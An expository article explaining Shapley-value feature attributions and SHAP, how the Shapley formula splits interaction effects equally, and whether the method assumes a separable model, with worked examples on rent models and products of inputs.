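# Shapley-value explanations and the assumption that a model is separable

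## How Shapley values explain a prediction, and what separable means

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group of players has produced together. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951 in cooperative game theory, the part of mathematics that deals with such groups. Machine-learning researchers later borrowed it to explain single predictions, treating the model's features (its separate inputs) as the players and the prediction as what they produced. When a bank's model scores a loan application, for instance, each feature, such as the applicant's income or debts, gets a number called an attribution. The attributions add up to the difference between this applicant's score and some reference score, often the average.

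Critics of Shapley values argue that whether one number per feature can describe a model depends on whether the model is separable, which roughly means that it is a sum of parts with no inputs in common. To understand their argument, readers need to know the Shapley rule, how a prediction is treated as a game, and exactly what "separable" means.

### Dividing the value of a game

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that gives the value each coalition, or group of players, can produce by itself. The empty coalition produces nothing, so $v(\emptyset)=0$. When player $i$ joins a coalition $S$, the value changes by $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. This difference is the player's marginal contribution to $S$, and it usually depends on which players are already in $S$.

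Suppose Ana alone can earn 10, Ben alone 20, and the two together 50. If Ana comes first, she adds 10 and Ben then adds 40. If Ben comes first, he adds 20 and Ana then adds 30. Each person's Shapley value is the average of what they add in the two orders, which is (10 + 30)/2 = 20 for Ana and (20 + 40)/2 = 30 for Ben. Each gets what they could earn alone plus half of the extra 20 they can earn only together.

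With $n$ players there are $n!$ orders, and many of them lead to the same marginal contribution, because it matters only who came before player $i$ and not in what sequence. Collecting the equal terms gives the usual formula:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\not\ni i}p(S)\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],\qquad p(S)=\frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}$$

The sum runs over all coalitions $S$ without player $i$, and $s$ is the number of players in $S$. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain that the weight $p(S)$ is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order of the players. For three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other player, and 1/3 for the coalition of both others.

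Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. *Efficiency* means that the players' shares add up to $v(N)$, the value of the full group. *Symmetry* means that players $i$ and $j$ get the same share if they are interchangeable, that is, if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither of them. Under the *dummy* axiom, a player whose marginal contribution to every coalition is zero gets zero. *Additivity* means that, for any two games $v$ and $w$ with the same players, a player's share in the combined game $v+w$ is the sum of that player's shares in $v$ and $w$.

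The first three axioms are easy to accept as demands of fairness, but additivity is harder to defend that way. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two" in their textbook. But without additivity, the Shapley value would not be the only rule that satisfies the axioms. For example, a rule that gives dummy players nothing and splits the whole value equally among everyone else satisfies the other three, and it would give Ana and Ben 25 each.

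### From a prediction to a game

Suppose a model predicts the monthly rent of a flat, in euros, as 400 plus 12 for every square metre minus 20 for every kilometre from the city centre. It predicts 1,180 euros for a flat of 70 square metres that is 3 kilometres from the centre. The average flat in the data has 60 square metres and is 5 kilometres from the centre, and the average prediction is 1,020 euros. The attributions for area and distance must add up to the difference of 160 euros.

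Treating this as a game requires a value for every coalition of features, including the one in which only the area is known. Like most models, the rent formula cannot be evaluated with a feature missing, so something has to stand in for the distance. The value function is the rule for choosing that substitute. Three kinds of value function are common. In each, $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input to explain, and $x_S$ is the part of $x$ that belongs to the known features.

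The simplest uses a baseline, a single reference input $x'$ whose values replace those of the absent features:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{N\setminus S})$$

With the average flat as the baseline, the coalition that contains only the area has the value 400 + 840 − 100 = 1,140.

An interventional value function draws the absent features from background data, usually the training data, without regard to the known ones, and averages the model's output over the draws:

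$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{N\setminus S})\bigr]$$

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes it as the baseline version with a random baseline, so its attributions are averages of baseline attributions. Other authors call it "marginal".

A conditional value function also averages, but only over cases that agree with the input on the known features:

$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

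If large flats tend to lie far from the centre, then knowing that a flat is large shifts the distances over which one averages.

With all three, the value of the empty coalition is the prediction for the baseline or the average prediction, rather than zero. Subtracting this value from every coalition's value gives a proper game. By efficiency, the attributions then add up to $f(x)-v(\emptyset)$.

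The interventional and conditional versions give the same numbers when the features are statistically independent. Otherwise they can differ even for a trivial model, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) showed in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Their model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so the second feature has no effect on the output. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data they are always equal. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2. Under the interventional version, setting only $x_2$ to 1 leaves the expected output at 1/2, so the first feature gets the whole difference of 1/2 and the second gets zero. Under the conditional version, $x_2=1$ implies $x_1=1$, so knowing $x_2$ alone raises the expected output to 1, and each feature gets 1/4.

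Janzing and colleagues object to the conditional version because it can credit a feature that has no effect on the model's output. Kumar and colleagues also discuss the opposing objection, that the interventional version runs the model on inputs such as (1, 0) that never occur in the data, where its output may be arbitrary.

### SHAP

Sarpong and Commey trace Shapley-based explanations of single predictions to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who divided the difference between the expected output and the actual prediction among the features and estimated each feature's share by sampling. The method became standard later, after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the name by which most people know it. That paper had over 29,000 citations on Google Scholar by October 2025, according to *Mathematically rigorous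 proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025).

Lundberg and Lee started from the observation that six existing explanation methods share one form. Each replaces the model, near the input in question, by a much simpler function of on-off switches:

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z_i$$

The switch $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_i$ is that feature's attribution. They argued that, among explanations of this form, only the Shapley values meet three conditions. The attributions and $\phi_0$ must add up to the prediction. A feature that is missing from the input must get zero. If a change to the model does not reduce a feature's marginal contribution to any coalition, the feature's attribution must not fall. They called this last condition consistency and thought that symmetry followed from it. Van Batenburg found a counterexample, so the uniqueness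 result needs symmetry as a separate condition.

The exact calculation requires evaluating all $2^n$ coalitions, which is more than a million for twenty features. Kernel SHAP, one of the approximations in the 2017 paper, evaluates a sample of coalitions and fits $g$ to the results by weighted linear regression.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, but because conditional averages are hard to estimate, they approximated these averages by assuming that the features are independent. Kernel SHAP therefore gives users the interventional version. Papers still disagree about which version is standard. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, call the interventional version dominant and note that the most common software uses it. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional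 Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, write that the conditional version has become standard.

This somewhat weakens the appeal to Shapley's theorem. The theorem singles out one division of a given game, but the analyst still has to choose the game. Sundararajan and Najmi say that the many versions make the uniqueness result meaningless. That seems too strong, since the axioms do leave only one answer within each version, though they do not determine which version to use. The objection about separability does not depend on this choice, because it also arises when features are independent, in which case the two averaging versions agree.

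### The case in which everything works

For a linear model with independent features the formula collapses to something familiar. Let

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_nx_n$$

An absent feature then enters a coalition's value through its average alone, so that

$$v(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{j\in S}\beta_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}\beta_jE[X_j]$$

When feature $i$ joins $S$, the term $\beta_iE[X_i]$ gives way to $\beta_ix_i$. All the other terms are the same before and after, and they cancel in the subtraction:

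$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=\beta_i\,(x_i-E[X_i])$$

The right-hand side does not contain $S$, so feature $i$ makes the same marginal contribution regardless of the order in which the features are added. Its attribution is the average of these identical contributions, $\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-E[X_i])$, which is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. For the flat, the area gets 12 × (70 − 60) = 120 and the distance gets −20 × (3 − 5) = 40, which add up to the 160. With the interventional value function, the derivation also holds for correlated features because it uses only their separate averages. The conditional version requires the features to be independent.

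You can read these numbers directly as changes in the prediction. If the flat had the average area, its predicted rent would be exactly 120 euros lower, wherever the flat is. Kumar and colleagues call it an "interventional interpretation" when someone uses attributions to judge how changing a feature would change the prediction. Despite the similar name, this is a way of using the scores, and people can interpret scores from any of the three value functions this way.

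The same cancellation works for arbitrary curves as well as straight lines. If the model is a sum of such curves, $f(x)=g_1(x_1)+\dots+g_n(x_n)$, and the features are independent, then $\phi_i=g_i(x_i)-E[g_i(X_i)]$. Game theorists call such a game additive, or inessential, meaning that every coalition's value is the sum of its members' individual values.

Scores need more careful reading when a feature's effect is curved. Kumar and colleagues give the one-feature model $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0 and the output at $x=1$ is 2, so the feature gets an attribution of +2. The curve peaks at $x=1$, so any change in $x$ lowers the output, although a reader might take the positive score to mean that a higher $x would raise it. The attribution correctly measures how far the feature has lifted the output above the average, but it gives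 no information about the slope.

### Fully, partially and non-separable functions

The sum of curves is the simplest example of a wider class. A function is additively separable if one can write it as a sum of functions of non-overlapping groups of inputs:

$$f(x)=f_1(x_{G_1})+f_2(x_{G_2})+\dots+f_k(x_{G_k}),\qquad k\ge 2$$

Every input belongs to exactly one of the groups $G_1,\dots,G_k$. *A Fast Differential Grouping Algorithm for Large Scale Black-Box Optimization* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition to break large optimisation problems into smaller ones, and *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) brought it into the discussion of Shapley explanations. A function's type of separability depends on the finest split it allows.

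The function $x_1+x_2+x_3$ splits into single inputs and is fully separable. The function $x_1+2x_2x_3$ splits into $x_1$ on one side and the pair $x_2,x_3$ on the other, and no further. It is partially separable, which means that at least one of its two or more groups holds several inputs, and the pair is a non-separable group. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ allows no split at all, so it is fully non-separable and its three inputs form one group. (Other kinds of separability exist, for products among them, but "separable" without an adjective means additively separable here.)

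One can detect an interaction by changing one input and checking whether the effect depends on another. In $x_1+2x_2x_3$, raising $x_1$ by 1 always adds 1. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 adds nothing when $x_3$ is 0, adds 2 when $x_3$ is 1, and adds 10 when $x_3$ is 5. Two inputs can also belong to the same group without interacting directly. Ren and colleagues show this with a chain of squared differences, and a chain of products works the same way:

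$$x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_4$$

All four inputs belong to one non-separable group because $x_1$ interacts with $x_2$, $x_2$ with $x_3$, and $x_3$ with $x_4$, even though the effect of changing $x_1$ never depends on $x_4$.

The lack of separability carries over from the function to the game. For $x_1+2x_2x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, the first feature alone has the value 1, and the second and third each have the value 0 alone. The second and third together have the value 2, and all three have the value 3. Sivill and Flach use a game with these values as an example of one that is not additive, since the single values add up to 1 and the full coalition is worth 3. The Shapley value still has to split the 3 into three separate scores, so it divides the joint 2 between two features that produced none of it alone.

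Here, "partially separable" always means that the variables split into groups that do not overlap, so the four-variable chain above counts as non-separable. Much of numerical optimisation uses the term more broadly, for any sum of functions that each involve only some of the variables, even if the same variable appears in several of them. *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithm for Partially Separable Problems* (Liu and Li, 2025) gives the example $f_1(x,y)+f_2(y,z)$, in which the two parts share $y$. The chain is partially separable under that broader definition.

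Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 that the Shapley value suits models that are sums of single-feature effects but misleads when features interact, a criticism that Sivill and Flach later put in terms of separability. They argue that for a function such as a product, a feature's score gives little idea of how the prediction would change if that feature changed.

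## What the Shapley formula does with an interaction

When several features produce value only together, the Shapley formula splits that value equally among them. Readers need to know this to judge Kumar and colleagues' contrast between additive and non-additive models, or Sivill and Flach's statement that the Shapley value assumes a partially separable function. The short proof requires breaking the value of every coalition into parts.

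### Dividends

A coalition's dividend is the part of its value that none of its smaller sub-coalitions produces. The term comes from the game theorist John Harsanyi, and mathematicians know the same numbers as Möbius coefficients. To compute them, one works upwards from the smallest coalitions. A single player's dividend is what that player can produce alone. For a larger coalition $S$, one takes its value and subtracts the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it:

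$$d(S)=v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}d(T)$$

Ana can earn 10 alone and Ben 20, so these are their dividends. Together they earn 50, so the pair's dividend is 50 − 10 − 20 = 20. If they earned only 25 together, perhaps because they compete for the same customers, the pair's dividend would be −5.

For three players, carrying out all the subtractions gives a formula with alternating signs:

$$d(\{1,2,3\})=v(\{1,2,3\})-v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1,3\})-v(\{2,3\})+v(\{1\})+v(\{2\})+v(\{3\})$$

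The function $x_1+2x_2x_3$, evaluated at the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, gives a game with only two nonzero dividends, 1 for the first feature and 2 for the pair {2, 3}. These match the two terms of the function. The pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} each have value 1, so the dividend of the full group is 3 − 1 − 1 − 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 0. With an all-zero baseline, the dividends match the terms of every polynomial without a constant term, because a term is zero unless all of its features are present.

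Adding the dividends back up returns the value of any coalition:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}d(T)$$

*Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) notes that the dividends are the only numbers with this property. They therefore describe the game completely.

### Equal shares

Suppose player $i$ joins a coalition $C$. The coalition's value is a sum of dividends both before and after, and every dividend that does not involve $i$ appears in both sums and cancels. The marginal contribution therefore consists of the dividends of those sets that contain $i$ and otherwise only members of $C$, a step that *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) also uses:

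$$v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)=\sum_{T\subseteq C}d(T\cup\{i\})$$

Now let the players join one by one in a random order. The dividend of a set $S$ goes to whichever of its members arrives last, because only then is the set complete. Each of the $|S|$ members is equally likely to be the last, so each receives the dividend in one out of $|S|$ orders. Averaging over all orders gives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{d(S)}{|S|}$$

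Ana gets 10 + 20/2 = 20 and Ben gets 20 + 20/2 = 30, the same numbers as before. In $x_1+2x_2x_3$, the first feature gets its own 1, and the second and third each get half of the 2.

The equal split follows from the axioms, because additivity lets us treat each dividend as a separate game and symmetry then requires equal shares in it. But other divisions also add up to the full value. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes a family of them, the Harsanyi set, in which each dividend is divided among the members of its coalition according to a system of weights. One of these divisions, the proportional Shapley value, splits each dividend in proportion to what the players can produce alone, as *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) explains. It would give Ben two thirds of the joint 20, for totals of about 16.7 for Ana and 33.3 for Ben. It is undefined for the pair in $x_1+2x_2x_3$, because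 both features produce zero alone and the proportion is 0/0.

The game itself doesn't determine who produced the joint part, so the equal split is a convention, though a reasonable one. An additive game has no joint part to divide, so every rule that takes a weighted average of a player's marginal contributions gives the same answer, according to *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*. When there are interactions, the answers can differ. The Banzhaf value, for example, weights all coalitions equally, so each member of a group of three receives a quarter of the group's dividend instead of a third.

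### The functional ANOVA decomposition

Statisticians have a similar way of taking apart a function, called functional analysis of variance or functional ANOVA, which Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, trace to work by Hoeffding in 1948. It writes a model as a constant, plus a main effect for each feature, plus an interaction effect for each pair, and so on:

$$f(x)=f_\emptyset+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

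The constant $f_\emptyset$ is the average output. The main effect $f_i(x_i)$ is the average output when feature $i$ has the value $x_i$, minus the constant. The interaction effect $f_{ij}$ is the average output when both features have their given values, minus the constant and the two main effects. The value function determines the kind of average. The same step-by-step subtraction produces the dividends, and Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) show in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that the dividend of a set of features is its functional ANOVA effect at the given input. A feature's Shapley value is therefore its main effect, plus half of each pair effect it takes part in, plus a third of each three-way effect, and so on.

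Suppose the rent model had been 400 + 14 × area − 0.4 × area × distance, so that the price per square metre falls with distance from the centre. With the average flat (60 square metres, 5 kilometres) as the baseline, the reference prediction is 1,120 euros, and the prediction for the flat of 70 square metres at 3 kilometres is 1,296. Changing only the area to 70 adds 120 euros, and changing only the distance to 3 adds 48. The total difference is 176, which leaves 8 for the interaction. The Shapley formula splits this 8 equally, so the area gets 120 + 4 = 124 and the distance gets 48 + 4 = 52.

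The distance has a main effect of 48, even though the formula has no term for distance alone, because the baseline flat has an area of 60 square metres and changing only its distance changes the prediction. If the baseline were zero for both inputs, the main effect of distance would be 0 and the interaction −84. How much of a prediction counts as interaction therefore depends on the baseline as well as the model.

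With a conditional value function, the game can contain an interaction even when the model has none. Janzing and colleagues' model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, with a second feature that always equals the first, is fully separable. At the input (1, 1), knowing either feature alone raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, so each has a dividend of 1/2. Knowing both adds nothing more because the features are redundant, so the pair has a dividend of −1/2, and each feature ends up with 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. A fully separable model is therefore guaranteed to give an additive game only with a baseline or interventional value function, or with independent features.

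### Different models with the same scores

The following three models all predict 3 at the input (1, 1, 1), and with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley formula gives every feature a score of 1 in each model.

| Model | Nonzero dividends | Scores | Fall in output if $x_1$ returns to 0 | Fall in output if $x_2$ returns to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2+x_3$ | 1 for each feature | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
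| $x_1+2x_2x_3$ | 1 for $x_1$, 2 for $x_2$ and $x_3$ together | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| $3x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 for all three together | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 |

Sivill and Flach use the model $x_1+2x_2x_3$ to make this objection. They accept that the equal scores measure how much each feature contributed, but point out that changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ would have twice the effect of changing $x_1$.

Dividends explain the mismatch. If feature $i$ returns to its baseline value while all others stay as they are, the prediction loses every dividend that involves $i$, and it loses each one in full:

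$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})=\sum_{S\ni i}d(S)$$

Moving a feature to its baseline value removes every term that contains it, but the Shapley value counts only a fraction $1/|S|$ of each, where $S$ is the set of features in the term. The Shapley score and the effect of the move are equal for every feature when there are no interactions. Otherwise they usually differ, by an amount that depends on the size of the interactions. In the rent example, moving the flat to the average distance would lower its predicted rent by 48 + 8 = 56 euros, which is close to the score of 52. In $3x_1x_2x_3$, the score is a third of the true effect.

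Some loss is unavoidable, because a game has far more free values than players. Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, count $2^n-1$ numbers for a game with $n$ players and $n$ for an additive game. With ten features, ten scores must summarize 1,023 values. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, attribute the loss to linearity, the axiom that includes additivity. Under linearity, adding a game whose scores are all zero to any other game leaves the other game's scores unchanged. At the input (1, 1, 1), the scores of the function $2x_2x_3-x_2-x_3$ are all zero, and adding it to the first model in the table gives the second.

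Li and colleagues show that this also matters for ranking players. They add players one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and sum the coalition's value after each addition. A good ranking makes this sum large. They prove that, with three or more players, adding to a game in a way that leaves every Shapley value unchanged can change which order is best. Using random search, they also found two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking is the best possible for each game separately but the worst possible when the games are added together.

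### A score of zero for an active feature

Interactions can also hide a feature completely. Consider $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1-2x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), again with a baseline of zeros. The first feature has a dividend of 1, the second has 0, and the pair has −2. The scores are

$$\phi_1=1+\frac{-2}{2}=0,\qquad \phi_2=0+\frac{-2}{2}=-1$$

The first feature, $x_1$, gets a score of zero, but the model uses it. When $x_2$ is 0, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. When $x_2$ is 1, the same change lowers the output by 1. The Shapley value averages these two marginal contributions, so they cancel. Someone who saw only the scores (0, −1) might conclude that $x_1$ could be ignored for this prediction, although returning it to 0 would change the output from −1 to 0.

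Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, call this "Shapley cancellation" and give it as one reason to build models from products instead. It is consistent with the dummy axiom, which requires a zero score for a feature that never contributes anything but does not require every feature with a zero score to be inactive. This kind of cancellation cannot happen in a fully separable model with a baseline, because a zero score there means that moving the feature to its baseline value would leave the prediction unchanged.

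### The best additive fit

The same scores have another interpretation, as the coefficients of an approximation. Suppose one wants to replace a game $v$ by an additive game, in which each player $i$ contributes a fixed amount $\beta_i$ to any coalition. One can choose these amounts by weighted least squares, that is, by minimising

$$\sum_{\emptyset\ne S\subsetneq N}w(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\Bigr)^2$$

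under the condition that the amounts add up to $v(N)$. According to Faigle and Grabisch, Charnes and colleagues solved this problem in 1988 and found that one particular choice of weights gives exactly the Shapley values. For a coalition of $s$ players, the weight is proportional to

$$w(S)=\frac{1}{\binom{n-2}{s-1}}$$

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values with a regression that gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions of features. With ten features, a coalition of five gets one seventieth the weight of a coalition of one or nine.

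With three features, all the weights are equal, and it is easy to see how well the scores (1, 1, 1) fit each model in the table. They imply that any single feature is worth 1 and any pair is worth 2. For $x_1+x_2+x_3$ this is exactly right, so the sum of squared errors is 0. For $x_1+2x_2x_3$ the fit is wrong by 1 for four of the six coalitions, which gives a sum of 4. For $3x_1x_2x_3$ every single feature and every pair is really worth 0, and the sum is 3 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 15. The errors distinguish the three models, but users normally see only the coefficients. (Shapley residuals, a later proposal, report a related measure of misfit.)

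Sampling more coalitions does not remove this misfit. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, ran Kernel SHAP 250 times on one prediction of a census-income model and found that nearly all of its error was random variation rather than bias. This variation shrinks as the sample grows, so the estimates approach the true Shapley values. But those values are only the best additive fit to the game, and the fit is exact only if the game is additive.

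Which fit is best also depends on the weights. With equal weights and without the condition on the total, the solution is the Banzhaf value. Faigle and Grabisch prove that every linear rule for dividing a game's value is the solution of some least-squares problem. The 1988 result therefore helps in computing the scores and understanding what they approximate, but it is weak evidence that they are the right summary.

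### Does the Shapley value assume separability?

Sivill and Flach make their claim while discussing the limits of their own method, which gives joint scores to groups of interacting features. For $x_1x_2x_3$, it can only return a single score for all three inputs, which they admit is not useful as an explanation. They say the Shapley value also assumes a partially separable function, and cite Kumar and colleagues. In the cited passage, Kumar and colleagues argue that the Shapley value makes intuitive sense for additive models and is "conceptually limited for non-additive models", but they do not mention partial separability.

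Strictly speaking, the Shapley formula does not require a separable model. It gives an answer for every game, and Shapley's axioms and uniqueness theorem cover all games. The scores for $3x_1x_2x_3$ satisfy all four axioms, as do those for $x_1+x_2+x_3$.

If a model is partially separable, meaning that it is a sum of functions of separate groups of features, then with a baseline or interventional value function, no set that mixes features from different groups has a nonzero dividend. Credit therefore stays within each group, and the scores in a group add up to what the group contributed. In $x_1+2x_2x_3$, the first feature's score of 1 would stay the same whatever values the other two took. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, call a model additive in a variable if it is the sum of a function of that variable alone and a function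 of all the others. The score of such a variable contains no share of any interaction, even if the other variables interact heavily. Partial separability does not change how the formula treats interacting features within a group, where it still divides the dividends equally.

For the scores to describe the whole game without loss, every dividend of two or more features must be zero. A non-separable model can meet this condition at particular inputs. In the rent example, a flat at exactly the average distance has no interaction effect. But if the condition holds at every input, the model must be fully separable, because then

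$$f(x)=v(\emptyset)+\sum_i\bigl[v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)\bigr]$$

and each term in the sum depends on a single input. Partial separability is thus more than the formula needs in order to work and less than the scores need in order to be a complete summary. Kumar and colleagues' distinction between additive and non-additive models is the more accurate one.

They also make the stronger claim that Shapley values are as uninformative for non-additive models as an equal split would be for linear ones, if someone wants to know which changes would move the prediction most. This is true of their example, a product of independent inputs with averages of zero, where all features get the same score as one another, whatever their values. The claim is too broad for models such as the rent formula, where the interaction is small and each feature's score is close to the effect of returning that feature to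 its average.

Even full separability does not justify the interventional reading in general. Kumar and colleagues' curve $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$ has only one input, so it has no interactions, and its score of 2 at $x=1$ describes the one-player game exactly. But one cannot tell from that score that moving $x$ to 0 or 2 would lower the output by 1.

One can find the effect of changing a feature by comparing its scores at two inputs. At $x=2$ the score is 1, which is 1 lower than at $x=1$, and the output also falls by 1. This works for any sum of single-feature curves with an interventional value function, because the average subtracted from each score is the same at both inputs. A single score is one point on the feature's curve, and a plot of scores for many inputs traces the curve. One can work out the slope from a single score only if the curve is a straight line, by dividing the score by the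 feature's distance from its average (if that distance is not zero).

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) tested this in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. They fitted a sum of single-feature curves to a travel data set, computed Kernel SHAP scores for new cases, and plotted one feature's scores against its values. The points lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature. They made the same kind of plot for a classifier that predicts people's income from the most similar cases in its training data. The scores for age were scattered around a general trend, because the scores for people of the same age included different shares of the interactions between age and their other features.

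## What happens to a product of inputs

The main example that Kumar and colleagues use against Shapley values is a model that multiplies its inputs:

$$f(x)=x_1x_2\cdots x_d$$

They assume that the features are independent and that each has an average of zero. Because of the independence, the conditional and interventional value functions agree, as Sundararajan and Najmi proved. Independence also makes the average of a product equal to the product of the averages, so that

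$$v(S)=\prod_{j\in S}x_j\,\prod_{j\notin S}E[X_j]$$

If any feature is absent, its average of zero takes its place in the product, so the coalition's value is zero. Only the full set of features can have a nonzero value, which is $f(x)$. The Shapley formula divides that value equally among the $d$ features, so each gets $f(x)/d$.

For the input (10, 1, 0.5), the prediction is 5, and each feature gets a score of 5/3, or about 1.67. But raising the first input by 1 adds 0.5 to the output, while raising the second by the same amount adds 5 and raising the third adds 10. The three equal scores therefore don't help someone decide which input to change.

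The scores do depend on the inputs, but they all change by the same factor. If the first input rose from 10 to 20, all three scores would double, including those of the two inputs that had not changed.

The example looks less damaging if one measures changes in percentages. Raising any of the three inputs by 10 percent adds 0.5 to the output, which is consistent with their equal scores. The scores also contain some information about slopes. Dividing each score by the input's distance from its average, which recovers the slope in a linear model, gives 1/6, 5/3 and 10/3 here. These estimates are exactly a third of the true slopes of 0.5, 5 and 10, so their ranking is right. But correcting their size requires knowing that the model is a product of three centred inputs, and someone who needs an explanation of a model often doesn't know its form.

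### A rule without additivity

Kumar and colleagues compare the Shapley value with the rule that gives up only the additivity axiom: dummy features get nothing, and the others share the whole value equally. (The formula in their paper divides by the number of dummy features, but the shares add up only if one divides by the number of remaining features.)

For the linear rent model, 400 + 12 × area − 20 × distance, the Shapley value gave 120 euros to the area and 40 to the distance. The rival rule splits the total equally, giving 80 to each, which hides that the area raised this flat's rent three times as much. For the product of centred inputs, the rival rule gives every feature $f(x)/d$, which is also its Shapley value. Kumar and colleagues base on this comparison their claim that Shapley values are as uninformative for non-additive models as equal shares are for linear ones.

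Returning the flat to the average area would lower its rent by 120 euros, and returning it to the average distance would lower it by 40, so giving area and distance equal shares hides a real difference. In the product, returning any one input to its average of zero lowers the output by the full 5, so equal shares hide only the difference in slopes.

Additivity is also probably not the reason the features receive equal scores. In the product, every coalition smaller than the full set is worth zero, so any two features are interchangeable. Symmetry then requires equal scores, and efficiency requires that they add up to $f(x)$. These two axioms determine the scores, with or without additivity.

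Additivity is also not necessary for sensible scores in linear models, although Kumar and colleagues suggest that it is. Game theorists often define a dummy more broadly, as a player who adds the same amount to every coalition, and require that this player receive that amount. In a linear model with independent inputs, every feature is a dummy in this sense. With the broader definition, the rival rule would give scores of 120 and 40 for the flat, as the Shapley value does.

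### How the reference point changes the scores

The equal scores depend on the averages being zero. Consider a product of two inputs, with a baseline $(a_1,a_2)$ that supplies the values of absent features. If the first feature joins first, the second is still at $a_2$, and the output changes by $(x_1-a_1)a_2$. If it joins last, the output changes by $(x_1-a_1)x_2$. The average of the two is

$$\phi_1=\frac{(x_1-a_1)(x_2+a_2)}{2}$$

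and $\phi_2$ has the same form with the features exchanged. At the input (10, 2), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature 10. With a baseline of (1, 1), the first gets 9 × 3/2 = 13.5 and the second gets 1 × 11/2 = 5.5. These add up to 19, because the baseline prediction is now 1 instead of 0.

The second set of scores is more informative about some changes, but not all. Returning the first input to 1 would lower the output by 18, and returning the second to 1 would lower it by 10, so the scores are in the right order for these changes. But raising the first input by 1 would add only 2, while raising the second by 1 would add 10. A reader who used the scores to decide which input to raise slightly would choose the wrong one.

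For independent features, the feature averages serve as the baseline, and Kumar and colleagues' result is the case in which all of them are zero. Equal scores can also arise from averaging over baselines that individually give unequal scores. Suppose each of the two features is equally likely to be 1 or −1 in the background data. At the input (10, 2), the four possible baselines give the first feature scores of 13.5, 4.5, 16.5 and 5.5. None of them gives the two features equal scores, but each feature's average score is 10.

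In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) found a similar effect in a trained model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. For one prediction, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, against 47 for the temperature. Yet in over 60 percent of the comparisons with a single reference case, the hour had the largest attribution in absolute value. Its attributions were positive for some references and negative for others, so they largely cancelled out in the average.

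Analysts often shift their features so that each has an average of zero, but this alone doesn't produce the equal scores. Suppose a model multiplies the length and width of a plot of land, and the average plot is 20 metres by 10. If $u$ and $w$ are a plot's deviations from these averages, its area is

$$(20+u)(10+w)=200+10u+20w+uw$$

The shifted features have averages of zero, but the model is no longer a pure product of them. Shapley values credit $10u$ entirely to $u$ and $20w$ entirely to $w$, and split only $uw$ equally. The scores are the same as before the shift. Kumar and colleagues' result requires a model that multiplies the deviations themselves.

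### A formula for any number of factors

A product game is a game in which a coalition's value is a product of one factor per player. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, give a formula for its Shapley values that avoids going through the coalitions. Let feature $j$ contribute the factor $u_j$ when it is present and $b_j$ when it is absent. In the simplest product games $b_j=1$, so an absent player leaves the product unchanged. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

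$$\phi_i=(u_i-b_i)\int_0^1\prod_{j\ne i}\bigl[(1-t)\,b_j+t\,u_j\bigr]\,dt$$

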